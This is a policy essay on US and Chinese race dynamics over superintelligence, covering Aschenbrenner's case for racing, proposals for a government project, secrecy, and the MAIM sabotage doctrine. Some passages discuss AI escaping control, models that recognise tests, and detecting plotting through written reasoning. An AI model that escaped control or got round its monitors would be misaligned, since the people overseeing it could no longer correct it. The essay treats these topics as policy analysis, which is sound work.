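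Professional opinion and official action sometimes match. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which is close to what 96% of respondents wanted. The committee left out a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. It could act on the narrower rule because almost everyone agreed with it and the military gave up very little. A halt has less support and would require the military to give up more.

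The gap is also smaller than the foreword suggests, judged by what respondents said they wanted. They asked for more testing, better safeguards and human control over the use of force. A government could do all of this, and so close the gap that Reiner and Shanahan describe, while companies still raced to build superintelligence. Reiner and Shanahan themselves recommend building up the capacity to test AI systems and reorganising the government "around a new logic of competition".

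Even the Future of Life Institute asked for less than a halt at the launch. Its representative, Hamza Chaudhry, wanted help for poorly defended organisations such as water companies, detailed talks with China about AI and a search for measures the president could take without Congress. Chaudhry may have thought this was all the audience would accept. But campaigners who ask security officials only for measures like these will learn little about whether those officials would support a halt.

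Advocates who tell security professionals that AI could escape human control are therefore often telling them what they already believe. They would probably do better to argue about whether American developers could prevent an escape and how bad it would be, since most respondents seem to expect it to be survivable. They would also need to show that an agreement with China could work, because respondents have little faith in international coordination. A follow-up survey could test this by asking whether respondents would support a verified agreement with China to stop building superintelligence, and what would change their minds.

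## How fear of superintelligence supports a race

An official can fear superintelligence and still want their own country to build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He agrees with much of what advocates of a halt would say in a briefing, including that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, but he concludes that the United States has to win the race to build it.

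### The case for winning first

The main argument is in *Situational Awareness*' chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. With some help from the other chapters, it comes down to six premises:

1. Companies will build superintelligence before 2030, and AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in under a year.
2. Superintelligence will let its owner defeat any rival, including a nuclear power.
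3. China can compete for it.
4. A Chinese victory could end political freedom for good.
5. Researchers don't know how to control superintelligence, but they can find out if they have enough time.
6. A treaty to hold everyone back would collapse.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its allies should get well ahead of China, ideally by about two years, and use part of that lead for safety. Once China saw that it had lost, they would offer to stay out of its affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted limits on what it built.

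Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. The American-led coalition was perhaps twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could create a similar gap within a year or two. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison does little to address James Fearon's doubts about overcoming nuclear deterrence.

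China was behind in 2024, but in ten years it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the whole United States has, and its AI chips cost only two or three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. It could steal what it lacked, and Aschenbrenner thinks a spy could pass on the key ideas behind a new model in a one-hour call. He admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend to do with superintelligence. But a dictator could replace police and soldiers with machines that never disobey, and then no coup or uprising could succeed.

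The last premise weakens the case for a halt the most. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so either side would have gained very little by cheating and building some more. If both had agreed to keep none, the first to cheat could have threatened to overwhelm the other. AI looks more like the second case, since a government that secretly restarted its programme might need only months to get a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner also thinks that by the time Washington and Beijing take AI seriously enough to worry about safety, they will have realised what they could gain by winning.

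How easily a treaty would break depends on how close states are to superintelligence when they stop. If they were only a few months away, a state that cheated could get there before anybody reacted. Stopping several years away would give inspectors and spies much longer to notice cheating. Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly about the first situation, while MIRI's draft agreement is meant to create the second through low limits on training runs and restrictions on algorithm research. But AI keeps improving, so the longer governments wait, the closer they will be to superintelligence when they try to stop.

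### Where Aschenbrenner leaves the pessimists

Alignment pessimists accept that superintelligence would be extremely powerful, and many think it could arrive soon. Some also share Aschenbrenner's worry about stolen technology. An advocate of a halt could therefore spend most of a briefing on points that support a race equally well.

They disagree about control. "I am not a doomer," Aschenbrenner writes in the *IIIc. Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which describes a two-stage plan. Companies now make AI behave well partly by having people rate its answers, but this stops working once people can't judge them. If an AI wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, a human rater couldn't tell whether it had hidden a security flaw.

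In the first stage of the plan, researchers would slightly extend people's ability to judge what AI systems do. AI assistants could point reviewers to suspicious lines of code. Researchers could also train a model to be honest on questions they understand, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. They might detect plotting by reading the reasoning that models write before answering. If these methods produced trustworthy systems somewhat smarter than people, millions of copies would work on how to control far smarter systems in the second stage.

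Pessimists would object that the second stage relies on AI to tell people whether AI is safe. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the problem and imagines developers with ambiguous test results, an AI they don't fully trust telling them that everything looks fine, and China close behind. He calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", though perhaps the only one available. He is still optimistic that it can work. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his forecasts, finds that later research on deceptive AI has weakened the case for this optimism. Models that can recognise a test are a particular problem, because the plan needs measurements that researchers can trust.

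An official could agree with the pessimists on all of this and still support Aschenbrenner's policy. As in the earlier worked example, an official who would gladly join a mutual halt may still do better by racing if China races. If the official also thinks defeat would be as bad as extinction, racing in response is the better choice whenever the risk of catastrophe is below 100%.

Pessimists can therefore persuade this official about alignment without changing the official's view on policy. To change that view, they would have to talk about China rather than AI. Aschenbrenner ranks the dangers much as this official does. He thinks misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI, and worries more about new weapons, wars and authoritarian governments that might rule for billions of years.

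Some military writing combines the same beliefs. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, accepts that any country that achieved superintelligence would still face existential risks. It nevertheless argues that the "Free World" should win the race and that the military should advise policymakers on how to do so. This is only one article, but advocates of a halt hope to persuade the kind of people who read it.

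Aschenbrenner's plan looks weakest by its own standard, the length of the American lead over China. He writes that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, because fear of China would push the United States through the most dangerous stage at full speed, so he wants a lead of two years. But MIRI's researchers put the lead at only about six months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, showing that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

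Aschenbrenner would blame poor security at American companies and have the government tighten it. That might stop theft, but it wouldn't stop researchers from changing jobs or Chinese engineers from having good ideas. Abiri also points out that training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. If the United States can't get a two-year lead, Aschenbrenner's argument supports a race that he thinks would be extremely dangerous.

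### Futerman's critique and the best reply

Part of Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* is a forecast, which he calls "not normative, but descriptive". In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that frightening demonstrations of AI, such as a system that helps amateurs make biological weapons, will lead Washington to consider around 2026 or 2027 whether it needs an AI Manhattan Project, and to decide that it does. If he is right, officials who become frightened of superintelligence will respond by building it.

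Futerman objects that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he claims to foresee, by telling officials that the country's survival depends on winning. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". Word counts are crude evidence, but Aschenbrenner's summary in *V. Parting Thoughts* has a similar emphasis. The summary lists three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "We need to not screw it up". The danger from AI itself appears only in the third, alongside the danger of people using AI to destroy each other.

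Futerman also thinks Aschenbrenner's argument is circular. Aschenbrenner says America can't pause because it must beat China, and it must race because indefinite pauses are "clearly not the way". Futerman would rather start from Nathan Sears's idea of a shared threat to humanity.

The best reply is that Aschenbrenner does give a reason for rejecting a pause, which is that governments would have an incentive to cheat. If cheating could give a government a decisive advantage within a few months, that incentive would exist however the problem was described. Critics who want officials to put humanity first still have to show that an agreement would hold if officials did so.

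Futerman gives two answers to Aschenbrenner's passage on treaties. First, a treaty's stability depends on what governments want. A government that mainly wants to be safe might prefer an agreement that preserves the balance of power, especially while nobody has superintelligence and neither side can be sure of winning. Second, even if a treaty would fail, governments could regulate AI as they regulate other technologies, without racing or declaring an emergency.

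The second answer is sensible but of little use to anyone who wants a halt. Ordinary regulation would probably let companies keep working towards superintelligence, and pessimists think that would end in disaster. The answer works better as a reason not to alarm the security establishment.

Futerman adds that superintelligence might be so expensive that only a frightened government would pay for it, in which case raising the alarm would make it arrive sooner. This was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. Abiri reports that private investors put $109 billion into American AI that year, and companies have since kept improving their models without a Manhattan Project.

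Futerman is more convincing about what would happen if the United States did get ahead. Aschenbrenner wants it to win a lead and then slow down at the critical moment. Officials who had spent years racing for national survival would have to decide that they were far enough ahead to stop for six months, while receiving intelligence warnings about China. American officials have misjudged a rival's strength before, as when they feared a Soviet missile lead that didn't exist.

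### Race rhetoric and the fight against regulation

Researchers worried about race rhetoric well before *Situational Awareness*. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict could become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation instead. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the security think tank CNAS, likewise argued that talk of an AI arms race rested on a mistaken view of the risks and was creating new ones.

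Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, points out that when American companies tell Washington that the leader in AI will dominate the world, Chinese officials can read the same statements. They might respond by speeding up their own work, or by trying to disrupt the supply of advanced chips so that nobody can get ahead. Advocates of a halt run the same risk when they tell American officials that superintelligence could overpower any army, because Chinese officials also learn what America might soon have.

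Werner thinks companies talk about China partly because it works. Competition with China is almost the only argument that still gets both American parties to spend government money. It is also a useful argument against regulation. Abiri, a law professor, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules to win the race and expect to write better ones from a position of strength. This makes sense only if a lead would last, if rules would slow companies down significantly, and if getting there first would make the country safer. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

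The main evidence about companies is what they wrote in early 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It also argued that the growing number of state AI laws could undermine American leadership, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google described a "global AI competition" and wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Amazon wrote that open markets and technological dynamism would best serve national security.

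These submissions show that companies used security language while asking for fewer rules. The companies may not have originated that language. The administration had already made "global AI dominance" its goal, so anyone who wanted to influence the plan had a reason to repeat it. Anthropic and OpenAI also used security arguments to ask for more government involvement, including closer work with federal agencies on security and the capacity to assess powerful models quickly.

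The security argument does not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, after supporters warned that America could otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law. Abiri calls the argument "nearly irresistible", which seems too strong. Still, a halt would be harder to defend against it than state regulation, because opponents who say that disclosure rules would help China would object much more strongly to stopping altogether.

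Abiri's reply to them would only partly help the supporters of a halt. Supporters could use the points that leads don't last and that a careless race would spread dangerous capabilities to America's enemies. But Abiri also argues that good regulation needn't slow companies down, and may even help them by making the law more predictable. A halt, by contrast, would deliberately stop some of the companies' most valuable work.

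A warning about AI can easily become an argument for building it. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Senate that AI could pose extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two or three years. In the same testimony he argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. A senator who accepted his warning could have come away more determined that the United States should keep building AI.

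### What a rival's weapons do to public opinion

Americans are also more likely to support developing AI weapons if another country is doing so. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults from April and May 2025. In the survey, 39% were in favour of the United States developing AI-enabled weapons for use in conflicts and 48% were against. Support rose to 53% when Gallup asked what they would think if another country was developing such weapons, and strong support about doubled, to 25%.

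Mentioning a foreign programme raised support for American AI weapons from 39% to a majority. The people who changed their answers, about one in seven, resemble players in an assurance game: they would rather their country held back, and want it to build the weapons only if another country does. A credible agreement to halt might still win them over, though Gallup's question didn't offer one. The 39% who supported the weapons from the start would be harder to persuade.

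The poll has limited bearing on superintelligence. Someone can want better drones without wanting a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything, and Gallup didn't raise the possibility that the weapons might escape their owners' control. Gallup also surveyed the general public rather than security officials, who know more about rivals' weapons and spend more time thinking about them.

An experiment could test the proposal more directly. Researchers would randomly assign security officials to three groups and give each group a short briefing. One group would hear that China might build superintelligence first, another that nobody could control it, and the third would hear both. Everyone would then choose between a national project, a verified mutual halt and leaving things as they are. The third group's answers would matter most, because a real official who hears that superintelligence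 is uncontrollable will already have heard about China.

### Warnings in Washington, July to December 2026

The second half of 2026 was a rough test of how the American government responds to alarm. It started mildly in July with the Pacing the Frontier letter, in which AI company employees asked for tools to slow AI down if necessary. Stan lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. They could do so without changing their plans because it didn't ask anyone to pause or slow down yet.

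The warnings in September were blunter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote on 8 September that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. Their proposals ranged from a select committee to a compulsory "kill switch" in AI systems.

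Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House was due to meet for only four more days before the November elections. Alarm also put some people off, including a senior Democrat who said anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

That weekend Amodei, who had argued against a pause in 2023, called for the race to slow down. President Trump responded with a series of posts on 14 September. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) describes them. Trump wrote that there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI — wins!"

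Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Trump repeated the point on 22 September, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He uses "superintelligence" for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Vladimir Putin made a similar claim in 2017, when he said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world".

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill the next day. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and systems that show early signs of these abilities, such as deceiving people or modifying themselves. It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The government would also have to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the American pause wouldn't wait for them. Casar said some people in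 the technology industry objected to this. The White House preferred voluntary commitments and agreed on them with AI companies in the White House Accord.

These events don't show what would happen if security officials came to fear superintelligence. Most of the warnings came from people at AI companies, and the security establishment played little part in them. Sanders talked about a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and about dangers to democracy and the financial system. Advocates make a narrower case to security officials, that superintelligence would threaten the state that built it.

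Trump isn't a clear example of Aschenbrenner's reasoning either. Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence could escape control and wants to race anyway. Trump dismissed the warnings, so the proposal failed at the earlier step of convincing him of the danger.

The politicians who took the danger seriously mostly asked for limits, which is encouraging for advocates. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, works there on competition with China, yet he called for an urgent agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. He didn't call for a halt, however, and Democrats may have been readier than Republicans to regulate technology companies before anyone mentioned extinction.

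Trump used competition with China as a reason to ignore the warnings, and told "Conspiracy Theorists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. A security official who privately agreed with Coxon would have good reason to keep quiet, or to raise the subject only as a problem that America had to solve in order to win.

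## Government projects, secrecy and military control of AI

Officials who fear superintelligence can already damage their careers by saying so. If AI research became a military secret, they could also break the law by explaining their reasons. Classification would change who sees the evidence about a dangerous model, who decides what to do about it and who can object. A campaign for a halt has to persuade legislators and voters, and most of them would lose access to that evidence.

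The government could cause much of this without building anything itself. It could classify a company's research, influence when the company publishes, or become a customer too important to refuse easily. But people usually have in mind a larger effort modeled on the Manhattan Project, which secretly built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

### The call for a new Manhattan Project

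The first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defines AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defence would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which puts orders for it ahead of almost all others at American suppliers.

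The plan resembled the Manhattan Project more in its urgency than in its organisation, because private companies would have kept doing much of the work. The recommendation includes nothing about controlling the result and no condition for ending the race. All 12 commissioners voted for the report as a whole, which also covered import duties and biotechnology.

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, responded the next day in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, calling an AGI race "a suicide race" (Tegmark, 2024). He expected AGI to improve itself faster than anyone could learn to control it, and thought the winner's own financial and nuclear systems would have little protection against it.

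Tegmark overstates how far experts agree about whether AGI can be controlled. He accuses the commissioners of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that it can, although their recommendation doesn't discuss the question. His alternative is for the United States to build "Tool AI" to strengthen its industry, science, health care and defence. This is more useful for a security audience, because an official who accepted it could reject the race and still have a technology programme to support.

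Two years later, the United States has no publicly known programme of the kind the commissioners wanted, though the idea spread. The think tank SCSP, which works on technology competition, urged "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. But private funding came first. The Middle East Institute discussed the Commission's proposal alongside Stargate, a joint venture that Trump announced in January 2025, through which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle planned to invest at least $100 billion in AI infrastructure. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared with the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI for scientific research.

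That same month, researchers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, warned in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) that AI outside human control could threaten the United States as a hostile state would, and that the fear of retaliation might not deter it. They wanted an isolated computer for studying rogue AI and teams ready to respond to an escape, but they didn't propose a halt. They also wanted an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where AI agents would search for military breakthroughs on a large scale. Officials and members of Congress were still discussing whether to fund a national effort.

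By June 2026, the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) was calling for "a new model of public and private partnership" after the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. The government moved closer to the AI companies with the White House Accord that autumn, but did not take them over.

### Gladstone AI's two plans

Gladstone AI, an American company founded by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, has proposed limits on AI and worked out how a government project might build superintelligence. The State Department commissioned Gladstone's first report, and work began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*.

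*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) proposes a plan to reduce the risks of weaponised AI and loss of control. The US government would begin with temporary safety rules and export controls. Congress would then create an agency to license advanced AI, and could make developers liable for harm, including under criminal law. An international agency would check that countries followed similar rules. The plan gives an example of limits strict enough that someone starting from scratch would need 18 months to train a model equal to GPT-4.

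A year later, in *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) described how the United States could build superintelligence itself. They had interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and AI researchers.

| | 2024 plan | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Make advanced AI safer and more secure | Keep a substantial lead over China |
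| Government's role | Regulator | Supervisor and part-funder of a project |
| Other countries | Safeguards in international law | Disrupt rival projects; cooperate only where no trust is needed |
| Loss of control | One of two main dangers | A serious danger for the project to manage |
| Power to stop | Emergency powers over dangerous incidents | Power to halt the project, and possibly a choice not to build |

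The 2024 plan and the 2025 report only partly support critics of security framing who might say that a warning turned into a race. The 2024 plan didn't call for a halt, and it already warned that rivals could steal American models. In the 2025 report, Harris and Harris treat a national project as conditional, describing problems that need solving "whether or not we launch a national project". They still took loss of control seriously. The alignment researchers they spoke to typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence between 10% and 80%.

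By 2025, Harris and Harris had become much more pessimistic about China. In 2024 they warned that countries might start an AGI arms race, but a year later they thought it was "already on". They also believed that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. In the earlier worked example, a risk above 10% would justify a mutual halt, but Harris and Harris didn't expect China to halt, so they responded to the risk by adding safeguards to an American project.

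A campaigner could easily misread an official's alarm about AI as support for a halt. A former executive at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, told Harris and Harris that if legislators knew how compromised one AI company might be, "there would be a significant appetite to shut this all down". In a footnote, they explain that the executive wanted to move the most sensitive research out of vulnerable companies, not to end it.

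### Who would know, decide and object

A government project could leave officials better informed. Harris and Harris heard from dozens of people that AI companies filter what the government learns, sometimes by keeping technical researchers away from officials. They want a project's overseers to talk to researchers directly, and they want staff to have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they do. A senior official might then hear about an alarming test result within hours.

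The public would probably hear about it much later, if at all. Harris and Harris list local government records and freedom of information requests among the ways secrets could leak, but journalists and campaigners depend on both. The published version of their report is heavily redacted, including several lines right after they mention that better intelligence on China might give the United States the choice not to build superintelligence.

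Generous and colleagues give another reason for secrecy, unrelated to China. Developers train AI on public text, including descriptions of how people detect misbehaving AI, which Generous and colleagues compare to giving an enemy the war plans. Hiding these methods might make tests more reliable, but it would also stop outside researchers from checking whether the tests work.

A few people would make the decisions in a government project. Harris and Harris would require the most dangerous training runs to be approved by several leaders, who together represent strategy, security and AI control. They also want a full-time specialist in AI control who reports to the project's leadership. Even so, they warn that a political appointee running the project for four years might have more power than any leader in history. Anyone who wanted to stop the project would have to persuade these few people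 from inside, as some scientists on the Manhattan Project tried to do.

A private company has more freedom to object, as a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

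The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about how the armed forces could use existing models, and Anthropic kept building more powerful ones. The company could refuse publicly and go to court, whereas the head of a laboratory inside a secret project could resign but might not be free to say why. The dispute is also a bad sign for any developer that wants to stop for safety reasons, because the Pentagon treated a supplier's refusal as a danger to the country.

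### What secrecy hides from a rival

Secrecy would also make it harder for China to believe an American promise to halt. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued that arms control is so rare because inspectors who see enough to be sure a state is keeping its promise may also learn enough to threaten its security. A state that hides everything is safer from spies, but it gives its rivals no evidence that it is holding back.

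Because a superintelligence project would be too large to hide, Chinese officials would know that America had one, but not how close it was to success or whether it had paused.

Katzke and Futerman think the trade-off is mild for superintelligence. They use two tests from a later paper by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. One is how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much inspectors need to see. The other is how closely the technology is tied into the rest of a country's military and economy, which determines how many other secrets inspectors would discover. AI in general does badly on both. Superintelligence does better, because building it would require exceptionally large data centres and nothing depends on it until somebody builds it. A government could also keep its ordinary military AI in separate buildings.

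But the project that Harris and Harris describe would lose most of this advantage. They write that it would have to include offensive operations against rivals from the start, and would use new AI capabilities in those operations as soon as they were ready.

| | Can outsiders distinguish it? | Is it tied to other secrets? | Prospects for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Hardly | Yes | Poor |
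| A separate superintelligence project | Mostly | Not much | Good |
| A project that also attacks rivals | Partly | Yes | Poor |

Inspectors checking that such a project had stopped training might find cyberweapons and plans for sabotage. The Pentagon's order to adopt new commercial models within 30 days creates a milder version of the same problem by tying the most advanced AI more closely to military work. Katzke and Futerman add that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computation.

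Inspection would therefore be easiest before a government project began. At that stage, satellite images of idle building sites might reassure officials who needed only modest confidence in their rival. Officials who thought defeat would be as bad as extinction would need much more confidence, and would probably insist on sending inspectors inside.

### Whether military use lowers safety standards

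Secrecy would matter less if the people working inside secret projects could be relied on to be careful. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that military competition is making AI developers less careful. Their argument starts from the history of nuclear safety.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought society should decide how much risk to accept, and technical experts should only measure it. For nuclear power, Starr suggested a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year for every million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Americans worked out limits like this during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

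Nobody has agreed on a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West think that companies and AI safety groups have relied on their own judgement instead, and that a supposed race with China pushes that judgement towards rapid adoption. They also accuse developers of using engineers' terms while abandoning their standards. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI companies apply the term to much vaguer claims, such as that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability. A military buyer who recognises the term may approve a system that nobody has properly tested for its job. Companies keep their methods secret and the armed forces classify how they use the models, so outsiders have little chance of catching the mistake.

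Engineers grade safety functions on four levels. At the strictest level, a function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest, once in ten. Most of the researchers whom Harris and Harris interviewed thought the chance of losing control of a superintelligence was at least one in ten. These numbers measure different things, but comparing them suggests that a superintelligence project would be far from normal engineering practice.

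The Pentagon's January 2026 memo, which treats moving too slowly as more dangerous than imperfect alignment, fits Khlaaf and Myers West's argument well. But later events have undermined their doubts about AI's abilities. They dismissed many claims about what AI could do for national security as unsubstantiated, and a year later unreleased models were finding flaws in the internet's cryptography.

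Khlaaf and Myers West also blame AI safety groups for promoting "existential" risks they consider speculative. This criticism groups together people who cite the danger as a reason to adopt AI faster and people who cite it to demand a halt. Alignment pessimists want stricter limits than Khlaaf and Myers West do, although the pessimists' warnings may still help those who want faster adoption.

Starr observed that military organisations and autocratic governments give more weight to the regime's survival than to harm to individuals. Such an organisation may tolerate accidents that civilians wouldn't, but it should be stricter than anyone about a technology it believes could destroy the state. The safety co-option argument therefore gives more reason to expect careless use of battlefield AI than recklessness with superintelligence.

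### The cryptography disclosure

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies didn't name the affected algorithms and that neither will publish its methods.

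They had good reason to be discreet. Replacing cryptography takes a long time, and an attacker who learned the methods could exploit the weaknesses before defenders had finished. The companies plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 to newer standards, which don't share these weaknesses.

Outsiders had to rely on official summaries, which didn't match. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two notices from 2 December. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat in one, while the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" in the other. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their message. *OpenAI, Anthropic say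 their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) treats the joint statement as a strong sign that no disaster was imminent, though outsiders couldn't check whether that was true.

The companies are also withholding exactly when they made the discoveries. A legislator deciding whether to support a halt would want to know how long companies had models this capable before the public heard about them. Chinese officials have a different reason to worry, because the US government, whose agencies break foreign codes, learned about the weaknesses before most of the people who depend on the affected cryptography.

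Still, the secrecy was fairly limited. The companies told the public within months and disclosed that their unreleased models had found the flaws, which a classified project might not have done.

### When a government project could make a halt easier

There is a reasonable case that centralising AI would help. Suppose five companies are close to building superintelligence, and each has an 80% chance of stopping after an alarming test result. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is only 33%. A single official in charge of all the work would be more likely to halt it if that official's own chance of stopping were above 33%. Competition strengthens the case, because each company will be reluctant to stop before the others.

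Secrecy can also help, because a halt is easier to enforce when fewer people know how to build superintelligence. Harris and Harris think somebody could leak a secret worth billions of dollars in a five-minute conversation. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research into better algorithms for a similar reason, so supporters of a halt can't object to all controls on information.

Harris and Harris also want their project's leaders to be able to halt development after a serious security breach, or if control looked too difficult or oversight was failing. Until researchers knew how to control superintelligence, the project would concentrate on the narrowest tools that could keep America ahead of China. This approach partly resembles Tegmark's Tool AI, though Harris and Harris mainly want tools to use against rivals.

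But their design also gives the project's leaders strong reasons to continue. Harris and Harris expect the project to cost significantly more than the $300 billion a year that the largest cloud companies were spending on infrastructure. They suggest paying for it partly by giving private investors a share of the profits from its models, so stopping would cut off some of the project's funding. They also report that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. Without cooperation, leaders would feel safe stopping only while they were confident that China was well behind. If MIRI's estimate of a six-month American lead is right, they would have little time to do so.

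A government project would make a halt easier only if it controlled all of the country's leading AI work, which the Commission's plan to fund many companies wouldn't guarantee. Someone with nothing to lose by stopping would need the authority to order a halt and direct contact with the people running the tests. Congress would have to decide in advance which results should trigger a stop, because real warning signs could be "ambiguous and easily dismissed", as Harris and Harris warn. China would also need a way to confirm that work had stopped, so the project would have to stay separate from weapons and intelligence operations. Chips that could prove compliance without revealing other secrets would help, but Harris and Harris thought in 2025 that these were years away.

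A government can also restrict AI without taking it over, as the Trump administration did when its export controls made Anthropic disable two models. Gladstone's 2024 plan would have created a licensing agency with power over how companies develop AI as well as how they release it. Such an agency would have less reason to race than a government project, because it could do its job even if nobody ever built superintelligence.

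## Deterrence by sabotage instead of an agreed halt

Officials who fear superintelligence but trust neither a treaty nor a crash programme can instead threaten to sabotage any rival project that gets too close to building it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) develops this idea and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

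### How the threat would work

A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear for its survival, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the technology and would endanger everyone if it loses control. The government will therefore try to stop the project before it succeeds. Because the rival can foresee this, it has less reason to start. Russia perhaps has the strongest motive to stop a rival's project because, according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay by supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting the technology first.

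Governments would mainly watch for thousands of AI systems designing their own successors with no people doing the research. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an intelligence recursion and think it is the most likely way for a small lead to become a decisive advantage.

A government that saw a recursion coming could respond in stages, beginning with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each stage would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attacks as a last resort and deny that they are calling for any.

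Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think it already describes the current situation, because no government needs permission to sabotage a rival. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that large data centres are hard to bury, most AI companies have poor security, and a few attacks on the chip supply chain could delay development for months or years.

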